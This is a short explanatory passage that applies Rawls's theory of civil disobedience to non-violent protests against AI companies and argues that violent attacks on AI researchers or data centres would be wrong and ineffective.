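John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that breaking the law in protest can be justified in a nearly just democracy if the protest is public and non-violent, opposes a clear and serious injustice, and follows sincere attempts to use legal means. Blocking a door for a morning is public and non-violent. It is less clear whether legal means had failed, because Americans had elected a new Congress six days earlier. Protesters could reply that Congress had already had years to act and that the companies release new models every few months.

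Attacking researchers or data centres would wrong people who could be stopped in other ways, even if the attacker believes that AI will probably kill everyone. It would also be unlikely to work, because other companies would carry on and the public would turn against the attackers' cause. The unilateralist's curse also applies here, since among a million people who fear AI, the first to turn to violence will probably have badly overestimated what it can achieve.
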